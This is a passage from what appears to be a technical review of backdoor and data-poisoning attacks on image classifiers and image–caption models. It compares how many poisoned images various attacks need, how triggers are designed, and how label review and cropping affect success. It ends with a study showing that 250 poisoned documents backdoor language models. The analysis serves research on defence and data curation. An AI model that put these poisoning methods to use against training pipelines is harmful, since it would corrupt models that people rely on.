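Abad and colleagues trained about 11,000 backdoored models to study what makes a trigger effective, in *SoK: A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (not the *SoK* on defences mentioned earlier). They started from networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over 1.2 million photographs, and retrained only some of the layers. They poisoned 0.5% to 2% of the training images, which is 250 to 1,000 images on CIFAR-10 and 500 to 2,000 on Tiny-ImageNet.

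Most of the tests used a square patch, and its size mattered more than the poisoning rate. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, widening a black patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the attack's success rate in one network from 40% to more than 90%.

The best position for the patch varied between datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, patches in the corners mostly had a success rate near 0% at poisoning rates of up to 2%, while patches in the middle worked much better. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, small patches did worse in the middle than in the corners. Abad and colleagues suggest that the best position depends on where the main subject usually sits in the image.

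The colour of the patch mattered when it changed the contrast with the image. A black patch in the corner of an MNIST digit had little effect, because the corner is usually black already. On CIFAR-10, replacing a small black patch with a white one raised the attack's success rate in one network from 10% to almost 90%, with 250 poisoned images.

An attacker can also use a stronger trigger after training than the one in the training images, so a curator who reviews those images sees only the faint version. Chen and colleagues blended a random pattern into 115 faces at 20% strength, which is hard to notice. The backdoor then worked 54% of the time with the trigger at 20% strength and 97% of the time at 50%.

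### The model and how it is trained

Training programs usually augment images, which means altering them at random, for example by cropping or flipping them, so that the network learns to cope with variation. Augmentation can cut off a corner patch or move it to another corner, while a pattern that covers the whole image survives more easily. Wu and colleagues think this is why BadNets was an exception to the fast learning they saw elsewhere. With BadNets, the network fitted the patched images more slowly than the clean ones, although the backdoor worked well by the end of training.

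Abad and colleagues found that the network with the most neurons, VGG, was usually the easiest to backdoor, and they suggest that larger networks have more capacity to learn the attacker's rule. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of three networks, however, the VGG model was especially vulnerable to a patch but generally resisted triggers that vary between images better than the other two did.

Vision transformers, large networks that split an image into small squares and relate them to one another, can also be hard to backdoor with few images. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, examined backdoored models from BackdoorBench's public collection. At a 1% poisoning rate, which is 500 images for the CIFAR datasets and 1,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, some of the models reached only 40% to 70% attack success. Attacks at lower rates generally failed.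 One attack, which uses a smooth pattern without fine detail, stayed below 5% success in every transformer available. Several of the other attacks in the collection let the attacker control the training as well as the data, so an attacker who can only contribute images might do even worse.

Many users do not train a network from scratch. They take a pretrained one and adjust it to their own images, a step called fine-tuning, and they may freeze most of its layers. This can make a backdoor either harder or easier to plant. Chen and colleagues compared a face-recognition network trained from scratch with a different, pretrained one in which only the last layer was retrained on the poisoned data:

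| Trigger | Trained from scratch | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Faintly blended sunglasses | 57 images for over 90% | 1,154 images for 95% |
| Blended random pattern | 115 images for 97% | 11 images for over 99% |

A likely explanation is that the frozen layers already respond strongly to the random pattern, so the last layer needs only a few examples to link that pattern to the target class. A trigger that the frozen layers barely respond to would be harder to link. This may also be why Abad and colleagues could not backdoor AlexNet, an older network, when they froze everything except its last layer. The success rate was near zero, and it rose only once they also retrained the layers just before the last one. They suspect that randomly switching off neurons during AlexNet's training also contributed to the failure.

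The length of fine-tuning also matters. Karayalçin and colleagues fine-tuned two other pretrained transformers on Tiny-ImageNet with 10% of the images poisoned. To get a high success rate, they used 5 passes through the data for a patch, but 20 for a trigger that slightly warps the image. Even with about 10,000 poisoned images, a short fine-tuning run might not have been enough for the subtler trigger.

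Experiments on larger photographs have used more poison. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) used 200 ImageNet classes and a default poisoning rate of 5%, or roughly 12,000 images, but did not search for the minimum. *CIS-BA* (2025) varied the rate for a model that locates objects in video. Its trigger was an ordinary scene, a person holding an umbrella overhead, and attack success levelled off once more than 0.9% of the training images contained it. Neither result shows whether a few hundred mislabelled images would be enough in a dataset the size of ImageNet.

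### The power to mislabel

These experiments let the attacker set labels, a power that label review is supposed to remove. They start from curated data, since people labelled the photographs in CIFAR and ImageNet, but the researchers change the labels after the curation is finished, and nobody reviews the result before training.

A reviewer could catch this kind of attack without noticing the trigger, because the label "bird" on a photograph of a lorry is wrong with or without a patch in the corner. The chance of coming across such an image depends on the class poisoning rate. In the largest CIFAR-100 attack above, a reviewer who checked 50 random images from the target class would find about 25 with the wrong label. In the CIFAR-10 attack with 108 patched images, which make up 2% of the class, the same check would have a two in three chance of finding at least one, and the reviewer might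 take it for an ordinary mistake.

Counts of one hundred to several hundred poisoned images therefore apply to an attacker who can set labels and keep them from being corrected, such as a dishonest annotator or someone who edits the label file after review. If independent annotators label every image by what it shows, an attacker who only supplies images cannot carry out an attack that relies on wrong labels unless the annotators mislabel those images by mistake.

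## Experiments in which the labels stay correct or are absent

If annotators correct every label, an attacker has to plant the backdoor with images that really show the target class. In the satellite example, the network can classify the marked forest tiles from the trees alone, so training on them changes it only slightly. Most of that change strengthens the link between trees and "forest", because trees appear in every forest tile and the square appears in only a few.

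In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) compared poisoning with false and correct labels on CIFAR-10. With false labels, a small corner patch worked with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the dataset. With correct labels, poisoning 1,250 images (2.5% of the dataset and a quarter of the target class) raised attack success above 50% for only one of the ten target classes.

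An attacker can poison even more of the class, but the network then becomes less accurate on that class's clean images. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested three attacks with correct labels on CIFAR-10, and all three exceeded 90% success when 70% of the target class carried the trigger. At that rate, clean accuracy on the target class dropped from 94% to about 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%. An owner who compared the classes could notice the gap. When Turner and colleagues poisoned the whole class, the network relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified the clean images of that class.

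### Making the real content harder to use

Turner and colleagues altered each image before adding the patch. One method used an image-generating network to blend the picture slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, made small pixel changes calculated to confuse a separately trained classifier. In an altered picture of a bird, a person still sees a bird, but the features a network normally uses to recognise birds are now misleading, so the patch becomes the more reliable clue.

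With a fully visible patch, no augmentation and 75 images altered by the second method, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the target classes. A fainter patch, tested with dogs as the target class, failed with 75 images and worked with 300. Augmentation made a patch in one corner almost useless, but a patch copied into all four corners worked better with augmentation than without it. Turner and colleagues suspect that augmentation makes the ordinary task harder, so the network relies more on the patch, which is easier to learn.

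The attack combining the faint four-corner patch with augmentation needed at least 300 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the dataset and 6% of the target class. In experiments where the faint patch succeeded more than 20% of the time, showing it at full strength at test time succeeded almost every time.

They also checked that the network was using the patch. In a run with 300 altered car images, the network fitted these images well during training, but its error on them stayed high whenever the patch was missing. When they replaced the calculated changes with random noise, a little noise strengthened the backdoor but a lot weakened it. Their explanation is that a very noisy image has no clear content, so a weak link between the patch and the label is enough to classify it. That link is too weak at test time, when the patch has to override a clear picture of something else.

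Larger alterations made the attack more effective but the labels less believable. Turner and colleagues chose a limit at which every image they inspected still matched its label. Some images from attacks described as clean-label do look wrong to people, however. Their attacker knew the type of network and had access to similar data. The attack was weaker but still worked when they calculated the alterations with a different type of network, trained on a different dataset.

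### Choosing images that are already hard

In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) put the trigger on images in a class that are hard to classify even unaltered. When they presented the work in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they gave the example of a stop sign. A network recognises an easy picture of a stop sign without the trigger, but has to rely on the trigger for a hard one.

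The attacker supplies the images for one class and knows nothing about the other classes or the victim's network. This is realistic for a collection in which each institution contributes a particular species or tissue type. To find the hard images, the attacker runs the class through a publicly available pretrained network, which turns each image into a list of numbers called a representation. Similar images get similar representations, so the attacker picks the images whose representations are furthest from their 50 nearest neighbours in the class.

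The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common network. The stripes are a faint wave pattern across the whole image, and the selected images were chosen using a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs.

| Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Class poisoning rate | Patch, random images | Patch, selected images | Stripes, random images | Stripes, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
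| 250 | 0.5% | 5% | 31% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| 500 | 1% | 10% | 45% | 92% | 61% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20% | 78% | 99% | 78% | 90% |

For both triggers, 250 selected images worked better than 1,000 random ones. Selection helped far more here than in Zhu and colleagues' attacks with mislabelled images, where it reduced the number of images needed by less than half. This is probably because a mislabelled image is already hard to classify from its content.

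In Nguyen and colleagues' random-image column, a plain patch on 1,000 correctly labelled images succeeded 78% of the time, whereas Turner and colleagues found that 1,250 were too few for nine of their ten target classes. The two experiments used different networks and training settings, and Nguyen and colleagues report only one target class.

On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, selection helped much less. With 5% of the target class poisoned, the patch succeeded about 6% of the time when the poisoned images were chosen at random and at most 10% with selection. With 20% poisoned, the best selection method reached 21%. Selection raised the stripes' success rate by at most about 10 percentage points, and the rate stayed below 60%. Traffic signs look less like the photographs the pretrained network learned from, and GTSRB has more classes, of unequal size. Microscopy and satellite images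 also differ from ordinary photographs, so selection might help an attacker less there than on CIFAR-10 unless a pretrained network for that kind of image is available. The selected images are also unusual for their class, so a curator who looks for outliers may examine them first.

### A trigger that resembles the target class

Zeng and colleagues chose images at random and designed the trigger instead. Their attacker has examples of the target class and some related public images, but no examples of the victim's other classes. The attacker trains a stand-in network on these images and calculates a faint pattern that makes that network more confident about images of the target class. Because the pattern is strong evidence for that class, the victim's network can learn it along with the real features.

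They compared this trigger with an ordinary patch on three datasets, using the same number of poisoned images for each attack. One of the datasets, PubFig, contains 12,454 photographs of 83 well-known people. The class poisoning rate given below for PubFig assumes that the target person has an average number of photographs.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Class poisoning rate | Patch, false labels | Patch, correct labels | Narcissus, correct labels |
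|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 88% | 3% | 97% |
| PubFig | 3 | 0.024% | about 2% | 0% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | 0.05% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 86% |

The CIFAR-10 row shows the effect of a label check most directly. With the same patch, dataset and number of poisoned images, correct labels cut attack success from 88% to 3%. For a pattern blended over the whole image, success fell from 78% to 1%. The 88% is unusually high, since a patch on 27 mislabelled images barely worked in Zhu and colleagues' experiment on the same dataset.

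Narcissus did better than the mislabelled patch on all three datasets, but its figures may be weaker than they look, for two reasons. First, the attacker triples the strength of the trigger at test time, from a maximum change of 16 brightness steps to 48. Second, a pattern calculated to resemble a class may push images towards that class even without poisoning. Zeng and colleagues' comparison table lists a success rate of 0.44% for an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model, but does not identify the trigger used.

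Most of the apparent success of BLTO, another calculated trigger, did come from the trigger alone. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found that BLTO succeeded about 99% of the time on poisoned CIFAR-10 models and 80% to 90% on unpoisoned ones.

The PubFig result is relevant to whether standardised imaging makes backdoors easier to plant. Zeng and colleagues think three images were enough partly because face photographs vary less than pictures of assorted objects, and partly because the images were larger and left more room for the trigger. The first reason fits the theory of low-variation directions, but the experiment does not separate the effects of variation and image size, and the ordinary patch failed on PubFig even with false labels.

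The pattern also contained a lot of fine detail, and a simple check for such detail detected every image with the pattern. Zeng and colleagues then designed a smoother version, and the check detected 59% of the images with that version. They used 400 poisoned images, or 8% of the target class, to reach 90% success with the smoother version.

### Pretraining without labels

Many microscopy and satellite models start with self-supervised pretraining, because the archives hold far more images than experts have time to label. In the most common kind, contrastive learning and its relatives, training goes roughly like this:

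1. The program makes two altered copies of each image, called views, by cropping it at random, changing its colours and so on.
2. The network learns to give the two views similar representations. Some methods also push the representations of different images apart.
3. The owner then trains a small classifier on these representations, using a modest number of labelled images.

The first two steps have no labels to check. An attacker can still target a category by putting the trigger only on images of that category.

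Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, tested a backdoor attack on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories of about 1,300 images each. They pasted a small coloured square at a random position on about 650 images of one category, which is half of that category but only 0.5% of the dataset. The labelled images used to train the final classifier were clean.

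The classifier was tested on 4,950 triggered images from other categories. Averaged over ten pairs of target category and trigger, it assigned 461 of them (9%) to the target with a method called MoCo v2, 830 (17%) with MSF and 1,442 (29%) with BYOL. Unpoisoned models made this mistake on 13 to 23 images. Success varied widely between targets. With BYOL, it was 6% for "vacuum cleaner" and 74% for "gas mask".

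Saha and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned images for MoCo v2. Poisoning the whole category raised the attack's success to about 34%. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, or about 65 images, the backdoored model hardly differed from a clean one.

Chen, Gui and colleagues repeated the 650-image attack and got much higher figures, including 51% for MoCo v2 and 70% for BYOL. They also trained an ordinary supervised network on the same kind of poisoned images, with correct labels. It reached 25%, while the four self-supervised methods they tested ranged from 34% to 70%. On CIFAR-10, the supervised network reached 81%, higher than the self-supervised ones, which ranged from 40% to 69%. Leaving out the labels therefore does not consistently help or hinder the attacker.

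### How cropping and grouping decide the result

Saha and colleagues suggest that the square gives the network an easy way to match two views, because it looks nearly the same in both. The network becomes good at detecting the square, and since the square appears only on, say, Rottweilers, the square's representation ends up near theirs. To test this, they made the square appear in only one of the two views. The average number of misclassified images fell from 461 to 52.

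Similar images have similar representations, so the effect can spread to related categories. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 categories, Saha and colleagues poisoned every Rottweiler image, which made up 0.1% of the dataset. Only about 2% of triggered images from other categories were classified as Rottweilers, but the five most common wrong predictions were all breeds of dog. In another test, they put the square on a tenth of the images in each of ten cat categories, and five of the ten most common wrong predictions were cats. An attacker who wants images misclassified as some kind of cat can therefore poison a small share of several related categories instead of a large share of one.

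A trigger is useful only if it survives the random alterations. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) designed one for this purpose, called CTRL, in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*. CTRL is a faint, repeating colour pattern across the whole image, so almost any crop contains some of it. They poisoned 1% of each of three datasets and made the pattern twice as strong at test time as in training. The class poisoning rates in the table assume that the attacker altered existing images.

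| Dataset | Poisoned images | Class poisoning rate | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 10% | 85% | 62% | 75% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 100% | 69% | 42% | 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | about 1,300 | about 100% | 20% | 38% | 39% |

SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam are self-supervised pretraining methods. In the same CIFAR-10 test, a randomly placed patch reached 33% to 53%, while a patch fixed in the lower right corner did no better than chance because most crops cut it off.

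On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, CTRL's success rate was about 24% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% (50 images) and close to 50% at 0.5%. Li and colleagues describe the 0.5% as 100 of 50,000 images, but 0.5% would be 250. Their headline 99% success rate required a trigger five times as strong at test time as in the training images.

They also worked out why a stronger trigger in training is not always better. Suppose a share α of a poisoned image's representation comes from the trigger and the rest from the real content, so that the representation is (1 − α)*f*(*x*) + α*f*(*r*), where *f*(*x*) stands for the clean image and *f*(*r*) for the trigger. Training makes this similar to the representation of the second view. Multiplying the two out gives a part that matches content with content, a part that matches trigger with trigger, and a part that pulls the trigger towards the content. This last part, which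 creates the backdoor, has the weight

α(1 − α)

The weight is 0.09 when α is 0.1, rises to 0.25 when α is 0.5, and falls back to 0.09 when α is 0.9. A trigger that is too faint has little effect, and one that is too strong hides the content the attacker wants to link it to. In the experiments, attack success rose to 100% as the trigger got stronger and then fell to zero. With supervised training, attack success rose to about 100% and stayed there.

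CTRL's success depended on the choice of alterations. Li and colleagues did not include blurring. When Chen, Gui and colleagues did, as many training programs do, CTRL succeeded less than 5% of the time on ImageNet-100 and 11% to 22% of the time on CIFAR-10. Without blurring, it succeeded 40% to 81% of the time on CIFAR-10. They poisoned about 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, which is 5% of the dataset, not the 0.5% they report. A curator might therefore disable this attack unknowingly by changing a routine training setting.

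The same researchers designed an attack called noisy alignment, which exploits cropping. Each poisoned image places a picture of the target category beside an unrelated picture with the trigger in its middle. When one view is cropped from the first picture and the other from the second, training pulls the triggered picture towards the target category. With about 650 such images in ImageNet-100, attack success was 65% for SimCLR, 71% for BYOL, 85% for MoCo v2 and 97% for SimSiam. Attack success stayed above 50% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, or roughly 250 images.

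Noisy alignment works with a trigger in only one view, whereas Saha and colleagues found that such a trigger does little, probably because of what else that view shows. In their test, both views showed the target animal, so the network could match them by the animal and ignore the trigger square. In noisy alignment, the triggered view shows nothing of the target category, and the trigger is the only thing that the triggered views of different poisoned images have in common. Real content weakens the trigger here for much the same reason as when labels are present.

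When Chen, Gui and colleagues required every crop to cover at least 80% of the image, the attack's success rate fell from 82% to 0.5%. But accuracy on clean images also fell, from 66% to 43%, because models pretrained this way learn much from small crops. Each poisoned image is two pictures joined together, which curators who looked at every tile would probably notice, so the attack is better suited to an archive that nobody inspects.

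Some other kinds of pretraining resisted Saha and colleagues' attack. They tested two older methods, which learn by solving a jigsaw of image pieces or by guessing how far an image has been rotated. They also tested the newer masked autoencoder, which fills in hidden parts of an image. None of the three pulls two views together, and the average number of misclassified images stayed between 58 and 82. The older methods produced much less accurate models. The masked autoencoder was accurate, but they retrained that whole network on clean labelled images, which may have weakened the backdoor.

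### When the reviewer and the model see different things

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes an attack by someone who can change labels but not pixels, such as a company hired to annotate images. The attacker picks a feature that some images already have and relabels those images as the target class. For example, if every picture taken on a cloudy day is labeled "forest", the network may learn to classify cloudy scenes as forest.

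The proposed feature is a weighted sum of the pixel values in the bottom right corner. The attacker relabels the images with the highest sums and later activates the backdoor by slightly adjusting the corner of any other image. A search for added marks in the training images would find nothing, because the attacker changes only their labels.

Checking labels works against this attack, however. Suppose the attacker uses 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images. If the feature is equally common in all ten classes, about 450 of them will be mislabelled, making up 8% of the images labelled as the target class. A reviewer who checked 50 random images from that class would have a 99% chance of finding at least one error.

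Datasets that give each image several labels, such as BigEarthNet, may be open to another kind of attack. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* mentions an earlier attack whose trigger was a combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. The attacker does not need to add anything to the images, but can activate the backdoor only with a picture that contains the whole combination.

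Image resizing creates the opposite problem, in which the label matches the picture a reviewer sees but not the one used to train the model. Training programs often shrink images before use. The simplest way to reduce a picture from 1,024 to 64 pixels in each direction is to keep one pixel from each block of 256 and discard the rest. An attacker who knows which pixels will be kept can change only those. A picture labeled "forest" can then look like a forest at full size but become a factory with a bright square in the corner when it is shrunk.

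Such an image passes a label check but acts as a mislabelled one in training, so the lower counts for mislabelled attacks should apply. The attacker has to predict the size to which the image will be resized, although the OmClic attack makes single images that work at several common sizes. The attack fails if the resizing program averages all the pixels in each block, or if the archive already stores its tiles at the size the model uses. A reviewer can also catch it by looking at the resized images.

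### What correct labels cost the attacker

The number of extra images needed to keep the labels correct depends mainly on how much the attacker adapts. With an ordinary patch on CIFAR-10, Turner and colleagues' attacker needed 75 mislabelled images but more than 1,250 correctly labelled ones for most target classes, over sixteen times as many. Altering the images reduced the requirement to between 75 and 300, or one to four times the mislabelled count. Nguyen and colleagues reached 90% success with 250 selected images, while Zhu and colleagues reached 82% with 216 mislabelled ones. The patches and networks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that careful selection can remove most of the need for extra images on this dataset.

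Narcissus shows that an attack with correct labels can work with very few images. Its 25 correctly labelled images did better than 25 mislabelled ones, but they carried a trigger designed for the target class, while the mislabelled images carried an arbitrary patch. The comparison therefore does not show that keeping labels correct does not make an attack harder. An attacker who used the designed trigger with false labels might need fewer than 25 images, which Zeng and colleagues did not test.

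Label checking also stops a dishonest annotator who has no control over the images, but not a contributor who supplies genuine images of the target class. The adapted attacks require example images and a suitable stand-in or pretrained network, which are both easier to get when the archive is public.

In self-supervised pretraining, checking labels does not change how many images an attacker must poison, because the labels are not used until the final classifier is trained. The difficulty for the attacker is poisoning a large enough share of the target category. Saha and colleagues' attack poisoned half of the target category's images, and it had almost no effect when it poisoned only a twentieth. Half could mean many thousands of images for a common category in a large archive, but a single contributor might supply half the images of a rare tissue type or land cover.

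## Web-scraped image–caption data and the effect of dataset size

Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels at all. Contrastive image–caption training, the method behind OpenAI's CLIP model, brings back a loose kind of label: the text that accompanies a picture on the web. Nobody reviews each caption, so an attacker who publishes a picture can also write its caption. Training goes roughly like this:

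1. One network turns each picture into a representation, and a second network does the same for each caption.
2. Training makes a picture's representation more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions.
3. To classify a new picture, the owner compares it with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a forest", and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because it needs no labelled images.

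Carlini and Terzis (2021) ran what they describe as the first poisoning experiments on this kind of training, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. Their paper is the source of the common contrast between curated datasets, where supposedly about 1% of the data must be poisoned, and scraped ones, where the figure is 0.01%.

### 300 images in 3 million

Carlini and Terzis used Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned pictures from the web. For each poisoned pair, they took a picture from the dataset, put a chequerboard patch in its upper left corner and gave it a caption that mentioned the target class. The patch covered about half a percent of the picture. Since the caption doesn't describe the picture, this corresponds to a mislabelled attack.

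The attacker has less control with captions than with ordinary labels. Training can fit a poisoned pair by moving the picture's representation towards the caption's, as the attacker wants, or by moving the caption's towards the picture's. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions, so that moving the patch's representation is simpler than moving every caption's. Even so, the attacker cannot be sure that triggered pictures will end up closest to the owner's description of the target class.

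Carlini and Terzis tested three poisoning rates and trained 32 models at each, which took about 10,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. With 300 poisoned images, or 0.01% of the dataset, the attack success rate was about 50%. The classifier had 1,000 classes to choose from, so guessing would give 0.1%. None of the poisoned models had a significantly lower clean accuracy. (The paper's text gives the lowest rate as 0.0005%, which would be 15 images, but its graph starts at 150, which is 0.005%.)

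Poisoning 300 images worked half the time. An attacker who wants the 90% success rate that Chen and colleagues suggested as a standard might need to poison more. Whether the backdoor worked also depended on how the owner used the model. Some models were vulnerable in zero-shot classification but not when Carlini and Terzis trained a small classifier on the models' representations.

The same paper describes an attack that used even fewer poisoned images, three in 3 million, to make the model misclassify one particular picture chosen in advance. The three images were copies of that picture with false captions, and the attack succeeded 40% of the time. It did not plant a backdoor, because it created no trigger that works on any image, and the model treats every other picture normally.

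### What made the backdoor stronger or weaker

Training 32 models for every variation would have cost too much, so for their other tests Carlini and Terzis trained eight and used a steadier measure. They put the trigger on pairs of unrelated pictures and measured how similar the representations became. Ordinary pairs had an average similarity of about 0.1. In a model with 0.01% of its data poisoned, triggered pairs had a similarity of 0.78, about five standard deviations higher. They call this distance the backdoor z-score. (Their printed formula divides by the variance, but the values they report fit the standard deviation.)

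A high z-score means that the model treats triggered images as similar, so it will probably put them in the same class, but that class may not be the attacker's. Models with 300 poisoned images in their training data had a z-score of about five and an attack success rate of about 50%, so a backdoor with a high z-score can still fail about half the time.

The position of the patch changed how many images the attacker needed. With 75 poisoned images, a patch always in the same corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while a patch in random positions had almost no effect. Above 300 images, random positions worked far better. Carlini and Terzis had expected random placement to be worse throughout, because it gives the network a harder pattern to learn.

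A patch 2 pixels wide did not work, a 4-pixel patch began to work, and a 16-pixel patch worked better, but larger patches brought no clear gain. Larger models were easier to backdoor. Models with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, those with 5 million sometimes did, and those with 30 million always did, with z-scores between 5.1 and 5.9. This agrees with Abad and colleagues' suggestion that larger networks have more capacity to learn the attacker's rule.

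### Later work on CLIP-type models

Recent experiments still use datasets of about this size. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) trains on the same 3 million pairs and notes that the original CLIP model used 400 million, more than 130 times as many. Any claim that 300 images would be enough at that larger size is therefore an extrapolation, although the threat to scraped data matters most there.

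*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) poisons the captions in Conceptual Captions. In its attack on a single chosen picture, success levelled off at 35 poisoned captions per picture. This is more than Carlini and Terzis's three, but 35 is the point where extra captions stopped helping, not the smallest number that worked. Choosing and rewriting the captions carefully also raised success, from 62.5% for a basic version of the attack to 83% and 87.5% for versions with one of the two refinements. Success on single pictures reached 50% by the second pass through the data, so a few passes may be enough for an attack on one picture. This is weak evidence of how many images a visual trigger needs.

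According to *BadCLIP++* (2026), poisoning a web dataset is a more realistic threat than taking over training, because such datasets are hard to clean thoroughly. This claim is about getting poisoned images into the dataset and doesn't address how many the attacker needs.

Some summaries overstate the original result. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) lists an attack success rate above 90% for Carlini and Terzis without giving a poison count. The original paper reports a 50% success rate at the 0.01% poisoning rate that made it well known.

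### The comparison with curated data

Carlini and Terzis write that earlier clean-label attacks required poisoning an average of 1% of the training data, and conclude that attacks on image–caption training need "orders of magnitude fewer injections". Neither of the two works they cite for the 1% closely matches their own experiment. Shafahi and colleagues' attack targets a single chosen image and plants no backdoor, so Schwarzschild and colleagues class it as triggerless. Saha and colleagues attacked self-supervised pretraining, which used neither labels nor captions.

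The table compares the image–caption result with Saha and colleagues' attack and two CIFAR-10 attacks from earlier literature on labelled data.

| Experiment | Training | What the poisoned images carry | Training images | Poison count | Poisoning rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | Image–caption | False captions | 3 million, scraped | 300 | 0.01% | about 50% |
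| Saha and colleagues | Self-supervised | No labels, real images of the target category | about 130,000, curated | about 650 | 0.5% | 9% to 29% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Supervised | False labels | 50,000, curated | 216 | 0.43% | 82% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Supervised | Correct labels, selected images | 50,000, curated | 250 | 0.5% | 90% |

Although the poisoning rates for curated and scraped data differ by a factor of about fifty, the numbers of poisoned images differ by a factor of only three. Most of the apparent gap comes from dividing similar counts by very different dataset sizes. The two CIFAR-10 attacks used fewer poisoned images than the attack on scraped data and succeeded more often.

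These rows are not a fair test either, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and tiny pictures, while Carlini and Terzis's model had to choose among 1,000 classes. Attacks can do much worse under less favourable conditions. On Tiny-ImageNet, 199 patched images with false labels succeeded only 5% of the time. But the table still shows that the hundredfold difference between 1% and 0.01% cannot be attributed to curation, because the training method, the accuracy of the labels and the size of the dataset changed at the same time.

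To isolate the effect of curation, an experimenter could make two copies of a set of captioned images, have people correct the captions in one copy, and then add the same poisoned pairs to both. Any difference in attack success would come from the quality of the clean data. Carlini and Terzis did not run this experiment. Schwarzschild and colleagues varied many features of their experiments one at a time, including the network, the use of augmentation and the limit on visible changes, but not the quality of the clean labels.

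The result of such an experiment is hard to predict. Noisy captions might make a backdoor easier to plant, because a model may rely more on the patch when a picture's content doesn't reliably predict its caption. They might also make it harder, if the model learns less from each pair when many are mismatched. Carlini and Terzis expect their attack to work for a reason unrelated to caption noise. They point out that image–caption models fit their training examples much more closely than new ones, so a few false pairs can influence the model.

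Scraped datasets are also curated to some extent. The title of the paper that introduced Conceptual Captions describes the dataset as "cleaned", and Carlini and Terzis note that builders of web datasets run automatic filters, for example to remove duplicates. These filters are meant to remove accidental noise, not to stop an attacker. Carlini and Terzis's main argument about curation is that an attacker can easily add images to a dataset that no human reviews. This would be true even if planting a backdoor took the same number of poisoned images in scraped and curated datasets.

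### Does the count or the rate decide?

Carlini and Terzis noted that at the poisoning rates of earlier attacks, an adversary would have to modify a million images in CLIP's dataset. That calculation assumes the number of poisoned images must grow in proportion to the dataset. They tested this assumption by shrinking their dataset while keeping the number of poisoned images at 300 or 75, with the patch always in the same corner.

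| Training images | Rate with 300 poisoned | Z-score with 300 | Rate with 75 poisoned | Z-score with 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.6% | high | 0.15% | high |
| 1 million | 0.03% | high | 0.0075% | high |
| 2 million | 0.015% | high | 0.0038% | lower |
| 3 million | 0.01% | high | 0.0025% | lower |

With 300 poisoned images, the z-score stayed almost the same while the poisoning rate fell by a factor of sixty. With 75, it stayed high for datasets of up to a million images and dropped for larger ones. Carlini and Terzis conclude that once an attacker has inserted enough images, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack.

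Although 300 poisoned images were enough at every dataset size tested, the results don't show that the minimum number needed stays constant as the dataset grows. The minimum could have risen from, say, 10 images to 200, and 300 would still have worked. It did rise somewhere, since 75 poisoned images were enough for a dataset of 1 million but too few for 2 million. A fixed minimum rate would also fit every row of the table, because all the combinations at 0.0075% or above worked and the two below 0.004% did worse.

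Testing very few poisoned images in a small dataset would separate the two explanations. If a rate of 0.0075% were always enough, four images would plant a backdoor in a dataset of 50,000. Carlini and Terzis did not test this, but results from other kinds of training make it unlikely that four would be enough with an ordinary patch. On CIFAR-10, which also has 50,000 training images, Zhu and colleagues' mislabelled attack barely worked with 27 poisoned images. Saha and colleagues' attack on unlabelled data had almost no effect with about 65 among 130,000. Both rates were about 0.05%, several times the rate that worked for image–caption training. An attacker seems to need some minimum number of poisoned images however small the dataset is.

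In Carlini and Terzis's attack on single pictures, three poisoned copies among 3 million images succeeded 40% of the time, but 15 among 15 million succeeded only 20% of the time. The attack did worse even though the poisoning rate was the same and the count was five times higher. This is weak evidence against any simple rule based on rate or count, because the datasets differed and, with 32 models, some of the gap could be chance.

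Schwarzschild and colleagues' test at a constant 1% poisoning rate also leaves open whether the rate or the number of poisoned images matters. As the dataset grew, success should have stayed level if only the rate mattered and risen if only the count mattered. Their four attacks, two with triggers and two without, did not consistently follow either pattern. Two of the curves crossed, so the attack that looked stronger on a small dataset looked weaker on a larger one.

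### Evidence from text

The cleanest test of dataset size comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the backdoored models produced gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in their input.

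Souly and colleagues tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents. At every model size, 250 were enough and 100 were not, so the minimum always lay between those two numbers. Larger models usually train on more data, and they also learn from fewer examples, so one effect might hide the other. To check, they trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The amount of clean text still made little difference.

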